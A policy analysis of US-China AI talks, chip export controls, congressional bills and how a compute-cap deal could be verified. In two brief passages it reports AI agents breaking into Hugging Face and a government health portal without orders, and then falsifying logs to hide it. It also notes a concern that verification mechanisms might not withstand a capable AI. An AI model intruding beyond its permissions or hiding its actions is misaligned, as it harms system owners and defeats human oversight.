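Four months after the suspension, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The chip controls were still in place, and Washington was about to add to them.

MacCarthy and Schonander argue that both governments already held this position, which comes close to saying that China conceded nothing. Zhao's account, given to Han before the Geneva talks, differs slightly. He said that China's policy experts supported limits on AI in nuclear weapon systems, but that the subject was "politically unappealing" to the country's leaders. He didn't expect much discussion of military AI at the talks. That same month, RSIS reports, a State Department official had urged China to match a commitment to human control that the United States had made in 2022.

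Within six months, Beijing went from avoiding the subject to agreeing to a public statement on it, without any public US concession on chips. Washington didn't have to offer China access to American technology to get a statement it wanted on AI.

Still, Lima was a favourable case, because the statement didn't slow any Chinese AI project, require inspections or stop any company from releasing a model. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons also protects the Chinese leadership's authority, much as permissive action links protected Moscow's. Asking China to promise to hold back a powerful commercial model would be very different.

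### The dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to revive the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Trump was lukewarm in public. He told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competing country, then said "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals.

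Bessent and He Lifeng chaired the first session together in New York that September, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. They are much more senior than the officials who went to Geneva. Washington had once tried to keep AI safety separate from China's economic complaints, but now the same two men were responsible for both.

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the leaders agreed at the summit to a Super Intelligence Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), described the same two arrangements but called the technology artificial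 intelligence.

The governments didn't explain what would count as an incident, but there had been recent examples. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. Nobody had ordered either intrusion. If something similar happened to a Chinese power station, Beijing might reasonably suspect an American attack, and the channel would let Washington quickly explain that it wasn't one.

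Beijing might not believe the explanation, since a country that had launched an attack would also call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, supports the hotline but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents before a warning channel between the two countries could work. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. Triolo suggested including cases where an AI agent breaks into websites in either country. Kyle Chan expected the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic damage, such as an accidental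 cyberattack that closes a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met Chan's standard.

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also confirmed the plan for direct warnings about serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports much the same aims.

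None of this would require Washington to change a chip rule. This approach is close to what Singer and Sheehan recommended, and Bessent paired it with a warning that the two countries should "harbour no illusions" about their differences.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Six days after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's remote access to advanced chips. That made November a much better test than the September summit of whether the controls block talks. Before September, the H200 decision and the Busan truce had let Chinese officials tell themselves that things were improving, but in November things had just got worse.

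Trump and Xi discussed AI anyway when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. In the same interview he said that the proper chip restrictions would be in place and that remote access "has been curtailed", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He treated the chip controls and the agreement on military AI as separate subjects.

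If Xi did agree to this, it goes well beyond the Lima commitment, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Lima commitment appeared in an official statement, while VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new one wasn't in any written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese account said AI should stay under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of what human involvement would mean. A commander might approve a whole operation and leave the AI to choose each target, or might have to confirm every strike. Bessent's description could fit either of these very different rules.

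TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. For now, the reported agreement is an American official's description of a conversation, so it deserves less weight than the Lima statement.

Trump made a broader claim on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. When NBC asked what the minimum guardrails might involve, Trump said he and Xi hadn't gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

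The officials' meeting due by the end of November should have started to fill in these gaps. 聯合新聞網 reported on 21 November that the governments had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade negotiations. The report came five days after the new chip rule, so Beijing doesn't seem to have cancelled immediately. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese business news site 财新网, still described the dialogue as set for November. Its author, Gilad Abiri, wanted the two countries to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

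It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead. On 1 December China's commerce ministry published a long list of complaints about American policy, including the new limits on remote computing and sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups, according to 聯合新聞網's *美政府示警大陸投資風險 陸商務部批：惡意干涉中國內政*. The ministry didn't mention the AI dialogue, though the statement would have been an obvious place to say so if Beijing had called off the meeting in protest at the chip rule. The omission doesn't prove much, because the ministry was responding to an American warning about investing in China.

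### Modest talks and costly promises

The controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking about AI. They met in Geneva, made a statement in Lima, and agreed in 2026 to a dialogue and an incident channel while the United States was restricting China's access to chips. This makes it hard to defend a strong version of Mallaby's argument, that China won't help with AI safety at all while Washington denies it chips.

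Refusing to discuss the controls may still have kept the talks from achieving more. The four agreements China has made so far require it to give up very little. It has not promised to stop training a dangerous model, to let foreigners inspect a data centre or to keep its best models off the internet. We can't tell from these agreements whether China would consider such promises if Washington eased the controls, or would refuse them whatever Washington offered.

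Most of the experts VOA interviewed before Shenzhen didn't expect promises that would require sacrifices. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Chan thinks a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

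McGuire and Mallaby can both claim that events support them, because both expect modest talks. McGuire's reason is that China still believes it can catch up, while Mallaby's is that the controls have made China unwilling to do more. To find out who is right, Washington would have to ask for a major concession and see whether Beijing refused outright or asked for chips in return.

Bessent came close to asking for such a thing in May, when he said the talks should keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Achieving that would require the ban on releasing dangerous open-weight models that Mallaby wants. By November he was talking about testing methods, human judgment and a warning channel, and the reports of his speech don't mention non-state actors.

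## Could an American president offer the controls?

An American president must be able to offer chips before Washington can find out whether Beijing would make a burdensome safety promise in return. Legally this is fairly easy, because a president can ease almost all the chip controls without a vote in Congress. Trump eased several in 2025 in exchange for minerals or money. It is much harder politically. By December 2026 both parties in Congress were close to writing some of the controls into law, which would prevent a president from bargaining those away alone.

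### What a president can change alone

The controls get their legal authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In it, Congress set out what export controls are for and left most of the details to the executive, so the chip rules since 2022 didn't need a vote.

Under the Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), the commerce secretary keeps the list of controlled goods, decides which exports need a licence, attaches conditions, makes exceptions, and can suspend or revoke a licence. Before amending the regulations, the president has to notify one committee in each house of Congress and explain why, but the committees can't stop the change.

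Congress was stricter about governments that support terrorism. The administration has to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing a shipment that could significantly help such a country's armed forces. The president also has to send Congress a report before taking a country off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. China isn't on that list, so a president can license chips for Chinese buyers without either step.

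The executive branch can end a rule's effects without repealing it. In May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told his enforcement officials to ignore the AI diffusion rule until the Bureau formally withdrew it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Bureau took another 18 months to withdraw it.

Opponents of a chips-for-safety deal would also struggle to fight it in court. American agencies normally have to publish proposed rules for comment, and people harmed by a rule can ask a judge to review it. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from both. Opponents could still argue that a decision was unconstitutional, but not simply that the Bureau had given poor reasons for it.

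In the Act, Congress told the executive to use the controls only as far as necessary to protect national security, significantly advance foreign policy or meet international obligations. The more specific aims it sets for them include stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, preventing attacks on critical infrastructure, preserving American military superiority and carrying out commitments under international agreements.

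An AI safety deal could fit several of the objectives Congress listed in the Act. A president could argue that a Chinese promise to keep dangerous models off the internet would do more to prevent biological attacks than denying China another shipment of chips. An opponent would answer that the chips would strengthen the Chinese armed forces. Taken literally, the Act requires the executive to further all of the listed objectives, which almost no decision could do. But because court review is limited, a judge would rarely get to decide whether a decision met that requirement.

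The Act also gives a president a reason to ease controls without any deal. Congress wrote that controls are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the same goods from another country, and it told the Commerce Department to check for this. As Huawei's chips improve, a president could cite that provision to allow more sales of older Nvidia chips. That would be lawful, but the United States would give up something it might have traded.

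In principle, asking for safety commitments in exchange for chips raises fewer legal problems than asking for money, as Trump did in 2025. The Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Neither rule would stop a president from asking Beijing for a promise about AI.

### What Washington traded

Biden's officials said before the Geneva meeting that the controls were not up for negotiation. That stopped being true under Trump. He traded access to chip-design software for rare earth magnets in the summer of 2025, and the decisions that followed look like this:

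| Decision | What Washington gave | What it received | Did officials call it a trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales, July 2025 | Sales of a chip it had restricted in April | Chinese rare earth magnets, as part of a wider deal | Yes, afterwards |
| Revenue share, August 2025 | Licences for the H20 | A promise of 15 percent of the revenue | Yes, with Nvidia |
| Busan truce, October 2025 | A year without the subsidiaries rule | A year without China's new rare earth controls | Yes |
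| H200 sales, December 2025 | Sales of a much stronger chip | 25 percent of the sales | Yes, for money; they announced no Chinese concession |
| Truce extension, September 2026 | More time under the truce, to 10 January 2027 | The same from China | Yes, but they said advanced chips weren't involved |

The government's handling of the H20 is the best evidence that officials had changed their approach. It stopped sales in April 2025 by writing to Nvidia and reversed the decision in July. Bessent then told Bloomberg Television that the H20 had been a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also linked the reversal to the magnets.

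It's harder to say what the US got in return for allowing H20 sales. Washington had already dropped its restriction on chip-design software in the same dispute over magnets, and Lutnick also justified the sales as a way to make Chinese developers depend on American technology. Nvidia had lobbied hard for them too. Officials may have described the decision as part of a bargain because that sounded better than giving in to a company. But they were willing to say in public that they had bargained with an export control, which their predecessors had refused to do.

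In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The deal was with an American company, and China conceded nothing. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government hadn't put the arrangement into a regulation. The payment looked a lot like the kind of fee that Congress had banned, although the government could have said that Nvidia was paying voluntarily. Nvidia had the best grounds to sue, but it had little reason to do so because it wanted the export licences.

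The Busan truce was a much clearer exchange of concessions. The subsidiaries rule, which lawyers call the Affiliates Rule, had taken effect on 29 September 2025. After the trade negotiations, the Bureau suspended it until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). China suspended the rare earth controls it had announced in response. The White House listed the suspension of the Affiliates Rule among the US commitments under the deal.

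Trump traded three restrictions for minerals. He had imposed the subsidiaries rule only a few weeks earlier and the other two only a few months earlier. In return for the minerals, Beijing got back to roughly where it had been at the start of the year. None of these trades changed Biden's limits on advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools.

Trump loosened one of Biden's limits in December, when he allowed sales of the H200 to China, but he asked for nothing in return. He announced that he had told Xi and that Xi had responded positively. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The United States would receive 25 percent of the sales. Lawfare describes the payment as a tariff, which the government can collect because the chips pass through the United States for testing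 on their way to China. An import tariff is easier to defend in law than a charge for an export licence.

The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Tencent alone could buy 150,000, twice the limit for each company in earlier press reports. None of the chips had shipped by then, partly because of Beijing's own limits on purchases, but Washington had approved the sales without asking for any safety tests in exchange.

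The US didn't make any of these decisions in exchange for commitments on AI safety. The security conditions on the H200 came closest, but they concerned who received the chips and whether American customers had enough. Those are reasonable concerns, but addressing them doesn't make Chinese models any safer.

The difference may be that a shortage of rare earths hurts quickly. Car factories stop when they run out of magnets, and their owners call the White House. Nobody in Washington was under similar pressure to get a Chinese promise about AI testing, and officials hadn't decided what promise they wanted. The record shows that an American president can bargain with export controls when he wants something badly enough, but not that Trump or anyone else wants AI safety that badly.

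### What Greer took off the table

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Jamieson Greer told CNBC that the US had taken "off the table" all the export controls "that are national security issues", The Korea Times reports. He called the most advanced chips "the crown jewels of American technology" and said they weren't really being discussed in the trade talks, according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28*.

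He had sounded more flexible in May. The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks* quotes him as saying the controls were "fluid" and depended on the threat, what was commercially available around the world and what the Chinese could already do. He also wanted American companies to benefit from overseas markets. He said it was China's own "sovereign decision" whether to let its companies buy the H200.

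The two statements don't necessarily conflict. A government can refuse to bargain over its controls and still change them whenever it thinks the facts have changed. CSIS says American officials traditionally treated export controls this way, and Greer may have been describing a return to that policy after the trades of 2025.

But the talks Greer was describing also extended the truce to 10 January 2027. As one of its concessions in that truce, the United States had suspended an export control until 10 November. If the Commerce Department extended the suspension to match the truce, Washington was still holding back an export control in exchange for Chinese minerals, whatever Greer said about chips.

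The words "that are national security issues" therefore matter a lot, because the administration decides which controls they cover and has changed its mind before. It restricted the H20 for security reasons and traded it three months later. It issued the subsidiaries rule to stop blacklisted companies from evading the controls, then suspended it within six weeks. Greer was probably accurate about the strongest chips in September, but a future negotiator could use the same words and still offer Beijing weaker chips.

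His statement was also about trade talks, so it doesn't show how the US would respond if China asked for chips in the AI dialogue. A different answer there seems unlikely, though, because Bessent leads the American side in both.

### The November rule and the officials behind it

The rule of 16 November 2026 on rented chips shows how much the executive can still do alone. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of a chip's power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading work over several buildings.

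The limit of 12 million units is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips by Nvidia's published specifications, less than 1 percent of what a leading data centre might hold. That is low enough to catch any serious attempt to train a leading model, while smaller customers can keep renting.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts using its existing chips to serve a large Chinese customer, it needs the Bureau's permission. Exporters have to keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. If a data centre won't supply this information, the exporter can't ship the chips and claim ignorance.

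The Bureau thought buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil were likely to pass chips on to China. It now also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to these countries, unless the recipient is an American company that operates there and reports every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

This leaves the administration plenty of room to bargain. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will consider licence applications case by case. They could therefore relax the rule by approving more of them. The Bureau is also accepting comments until 19 January 2027, nine days after the truce runs out, and could then raise the limit or narrow the definition of a Chinese customer. The rule resembles the restrictions that Trump traded in 2025 in that it is new, Beijing dislikes it, and the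 president can withdraw it without anyone else's approval.

There is no sign that officials wrote the rule for that purpose. They had long been working on the problem, and members of both parties wanted them to act. A president who offered to withdraw the rule a few months later, even in exchange for a good safety commitment, would have to explain why Chinese companies could safely rent the chips after all.

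He would also have to get his own officials to agree. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but Katten reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. This unusual arrangement came during a public dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company whose staff allegedly helped Chinese customers get restricted Nvidia chips. Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury and several other agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. Democratic senator Maria Cantwell asked why Lutnick's Commerce Department hadn't acted after receiving a classified warning about the company in May.

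The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure, and Trump defended Lutnick. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats were by then investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions.

The problem for a Chinese negotiator is that Bessent runs the talks while Lutnick's department issues the licences. The November rule suggests that the Treasury can prevail with White House support, at least when the Treasury wants tighter controls. Bessent hasn't shown that he could get a reluctant Commerce Department to loosen them, although Lutnick has generally been more willing than Bessent to let Nvidia sell.

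### What Congress would take away

Congress can remove much of this discretion by writing a control into law. Its first serious attempt was the GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren. The act would have let American companies buy advanced AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it after the White House objected, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

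The bill that took its place, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, started as a plan for Congress to review chip sales as it reviews major arms sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, less than two weeks after Trump announced the H200 decision. As introduced, it would have amended the 2018 Act to require licences for certain chips. The administration would have had to tell Congress before approving a sale, and Congress would have had 30 days to block it with a joint resolution, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*.

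David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post that accused Mast of trying to limit the president's authority. The activist Laura Loomer warned that if Democrats won the House, Hakeem Jeffries could use the bill to approve sales to China. Mast replied that these were Nvidia's lobbying points. A day after Newsmax reported the argument, his committee approved the bill 42 to 2.

That vote is the best single measure of opposition to looser controls. Nearly every Republican on the committee voted to restrain a Republican president on a policy he had just announced. But a committee that oversees export controls attracts members who care about them, and approving a bill in committee is easier than passing it over a president's objections.

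Mast's original plan was also weaker than it sounded, because a president can veto a joint resolution and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. In 2019, Trump vetoed several resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of the vetoes. Under the original bill, he could probably have made a chips-for-safety deal if he was willing to accept a month of embarrassing opposition in Congress.

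The version that congressional leaders agreed on a year later goes further. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Banks and Warren got the bill into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026. On 3 December the last of the leaders whose approval was needed agreed to include it and two other bills in the final text. It would stop sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Neither house had yet passed the final text, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

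The five main bills stood as follows on 4 December 2026:

| Bill | Leading sponsors | Progress | What it would take from the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI | Banks (R) and Warren (D) | Passed the Senate in 2025; removed from that year's final defence bill | Freedom to license advanced chips for China while American buyers were waiting |
| AI OVERWATCH | Mast (R) in the House; Banks and Warren in the Senate | Passed committee 42–2; cleared for the final defence bill | Power to allow Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months |
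| Chip Security | Representatives Bill Huizenga (R) and Bill Foster (D) | Cleared for the final defence bill | Power to let advanced chips go abroad without a tracking system |
| MATCH | Senator Pete Ricketts (R) | Cleared for the final defence bill | Freedom to leave gaps in allied controls on chipmaking tools |
| Remote Access Security | Representative Mike Lawler (R) | Passed the House; not one of the three bills in the defence package | Very little; it would give him clearer power over rented compute |

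The MATCH Act would do the most damage to a possible bargain. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as Japan and the Netherlands. If the negotiations failed, the administration would have to apply American controls to those countries' companies. Congress softened one part of the bill, so ASML and other toolmakers could still service restricted machines in China with Washington's permission. That would leave the president some control over how quickly the bill affected Chinese factories.

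If the MATCH Act passes, a president can't honestly promise Beijing that he will leave the tool controls as they are, because Congress will have ordered him to change them. He could offer generous permits for servicing existing machines. Chinese chipmakers would find these useful, but Beijing would value them much less than a promise to leave the controls unchanged.

The Chip Security Act is less of an obstacle. It would require exported advanced chips to have a way to show their location or keep track of stock. This could make a Chinese buyer more nervous about hidden backdoors, but it wouldn't by itself prevent a sale.

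AI OVERWATCH also includes provisions, which the White House helped add, to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips overseas, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act therefore matters less than it did when the House passed it. That act would have let the government control the renting itself, whereas the November rule targets the same activity by controlling what data centres do with the chips. If AI OVERWATCH becomes law, the president may be less free to trade away the November rule than he was to trade the H20.

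Trump's administration hadn't endorsed any of the three bills by mid-November, although it had given lawmakers technical advice on the MATCH Act. This was still a big shift from 2025, when the White House helped to defeat GAIN AI. The White House usually lobbies for changes while the two houses agree on a final defence bill, but Eastland reports that the three bills came through with few changes. Trump could veto the whole package. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

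The midterm elections strengthened the lawmakers who want tighter controls. From January 2027 Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If everyone voted and the Democrats stayed together, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. The vote in Mast's committee suggests they might win that many Republicans on this subject, though it would be difficult on most others.

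Loomer's warning about Jeffries also looks wrong now, since the incoming Speaker strongly supports the chip restrictions in the defence bill. The scandal at Nvidia has added to the pressure. In November Huang admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing rejects. He resigned, but the company reinstated him after Trump lobbied its board. Senate Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration.

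The new Congress may care more about AI safety than the old one. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), though many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills. Even voters who were worried about dangerous models wouldn't necessarily want China to have more chips, and the Democrats who talk most about AI safety tend to support the chip bills too. A president who offered to ease controls in exchange for safety commitments would be asking those Democrats to choose between chip controls and AI safety, when they think they can have both.

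### Which offers remain

A president could no longer promise Beijing a general standstill with much confidence. He can promise that his own officials won't add controls, but he can't promise that Congress won't, and the three bills would require him to add some. The November rule also showed Beijing that the administration itself was willing to tighten controls during a truce.

A narrower standstill is still possible. The subsidiaries rule is the obvious thing to include, since the Bureau created it, suspended it and could suspend it again. None of the three bills in the defence package targets it. Washington could also promise to give notice before putting major Chinese AI companies on the Entity List. But Beijing thinks it has already made concessions in return for the suspension, so Washington would have to ask for something extra when the truce comes up for renewal in January. A modest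 promise, such as reporting serious AI incidents, is a more realistic request than a ban on open-weight models.

The president could also legally offer older chips. The 18-month ban in AI OVERWATCH would apply to Blackwell and its equivalents, so the administration could keep licensing the H200. But Congress might make those sales politically awkward. Mast's first draft covered any chip at least as good as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). If the final text keeps a review at that level, lawmakers would get a chance to oppose every large sale. They would be especially likely to object to sales to Tencent and Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

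The bigger problem is that Trump has already allowed H200 sales to China, so he can no longer offer that permission in return for a safety commitment. Washington could still offer to remove the conditions on sales, or threaten to withdraw the licences if Beijing refused to make a commitment, but it has less leverage because China has limited its own purchases. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling the chip there. Even with a president's permission, sales would depend on Nvidia's willingness to sell and Beijing's willingness to let customers buy.

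Blackwell chips would be a much more attractive offer. Trump has repeatedly said that China shouldn't have them, though he has also talked about selling them in two or three years. If AI OVERWATCH becomes law at the end of 2026 and its ban lasts only 18 months, the ban would expire in the middle of 2028, about seven months before he leaves office. Nvidia is already selling the next generation, Vera Rubin, so by then Blackwell would be an older chip, as the H200 was when Trump allowed its sale to China. So Trump could conceivably offer Blackwells in exchange for safety commitments in 2028, if he doesn't promise the sales for nothing first. Before Congress settled on 18 months, Lau and colleagues described a version of the bill that would have banned the most advanced chips permanently.

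The main controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory are the hardest to offer. Presidents have had the legal power to loosen either one by changing a regulation since Biden introduced them, but Trump kept the memory controls in 2025 even while trading other restrictions. More memory would help Huawei replace Nvidia, so even American companies that want to sell to China have little reason to support loosening the memory controls. The MATCH Act would soon tighten the tool controls. To ease either control, a president would need a Chinese commitment valuable enough to persuade a Congress that is trying to tighten both the controls and its supervision of him.

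## Could a chips-for-safety deal be kept?

Even if a president won Congress over and Beijing offered a promise worth having, no court could make either government keep its word. Each would stay in the deal only while it expected to lose by leaving, and each would want to catch the other cheating before giving too much away itself. American officials could check some Chinese promises from Washington, though others would need inspectors inside Chinese data centres, so McGuire's view that nobody could verify a limit on Chinese AI is too sweeping.

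### What an outsider could check

China could plausibly offer four commitments:

| Commitment | What an outsider could check | What China could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| No open-weight releases of dangerous models | Any public release, within hours | Copies that a lab passes on privately |
| Testing before release | Published results, and how the released model behaves | Whether the tests came first, bad results, and models for internal use |
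| Notices of serious incidents | Incidents that cause damage outside China | Accidents inside a lab or a government network |
| A cap on training compute | Large data centres, and what they run if inspectors can get in | Smaller or disguised data centres |

A ban on publishing dangerous models would be the easiest commitment to police. A lab that publishes a model wants people to find it, so American officials could download it the same day and test it. But anyone else could download it too, so Washington could not undo the breach even with strong evidence of it. Unless the ban defined a dangerous model precisely, a lab could also publish a borderline one and argue afterwards that it was allowed.

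Beijing would probably want the same ban on American companies. McGuire warned on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that regulating open models raises free speech problems under the US Constitution. Washington might therefore find it harder than Beijing would to impose the ban on its own companies.

If the two countries promised to test models before release, outsiders could check the released models more easily than they could check the testing. American officials can run their own tests on a Chinese model after its release, as they have with DeepSeek's. Those tests would show whether the model was dangerous, but not whether the lab had tested it first or had withheld its worst findings. The two countries could let each other's testers try a model before release, but that would give each company's main foreign rivals an early look at a valuable product.

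Incident notices are harder to check because a year without one could mean that Beijing had no serious incidents, kept them quiet, or didn't know about them. A company could miss an incident on its own systems. VOA reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Triolo told VOA that a warning channel would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information they sent through it.

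Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, also asked in The Straits Times who would be at each end of the channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September. Bessent described the plan on 10 November but didn't say whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

### Checking a cap on training compute

A cap would constrain China the most, and it would need by far the most checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements, mostly by controlling hardware. It gives inspectors three jobs: making sure that known data centres obey the cap, that new chips go only to known data centres, and that no large data centre stays hidden.

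They think the first two are manageable. Seven of the eight proposals would put inspectors inside data centres. The inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power use, and could rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results matched. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make the essential parts.

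The third job is the hardest. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, it found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. If a government were deliberately hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

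Whether a hidden site of that size matters depends on the cap. Four of the eight proposals would forbid training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. For comparison, outsiders estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If developers got 40 percent of that in practice, a hidden site would reach various caps in about these times:

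| Cap on one training run | Hidden site with 10,000 H100s | Hidden site with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 10 months | 1 month |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 10 months |

Satellites would therefore protect fairly well against breaches of the loosest cap but hardly at all against breaches of the strict ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. The governments would have to lower the cap over time to keep covering dangerous models, and each reduction would bring it closer to the range where cheating is easy.

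Counting chips inside China would also miss the training that Chinese companies do elsewhere. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which are illegal to export to China. DePue made the claim in a social media post, so it needs confirming. But if the companies rented those chips abroad, Washington could check that part of their training more easily than any they did in China.

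Some of the best methods for checking a cap aren't working products yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) list mechanisms that researchers would need to start developing early. They warn that it may be very difficult to build any that could withstand a highly capable AI's attempts to defeat them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether the methods are technically possible, and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

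Politics may be the bigger obstacle. Beijing would be very unlikely to let in American inspectors unless Chinese inspectors could visit American data centres, and it would expect a cap on American companies too. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

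The United States and China could start with a joint experiment in verification. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that each side must be able to verify the other's commitments, probably by tracking compute, and suggest the Joint Verification Experiment as a model. In that experiment, in 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. They were trying to settle a dispute over how to enforce a 1974 limit on the size of underground tests, which both countries ratified in 1990. An AI version might let each side's experts measure one declared training run in the other's country. This would show whether the methods work on a known data centre, though it wouldn't find a hidden one.

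### What Washington could take back

China could drop any of the four promises in a day. How quickly Washington could respond by withdrawing its own side of the bargain depends on what it had given:

| Concession | How fast Washington could withdraw it | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Standstill | Days | Whatever it had bought or built in the meantime |
| Rented access | Almost at once for a known customer | The models it had already trained |
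| Finished chips | Days for new shipments, never for delivered chips | Every delivered chip for the rest of its working life |
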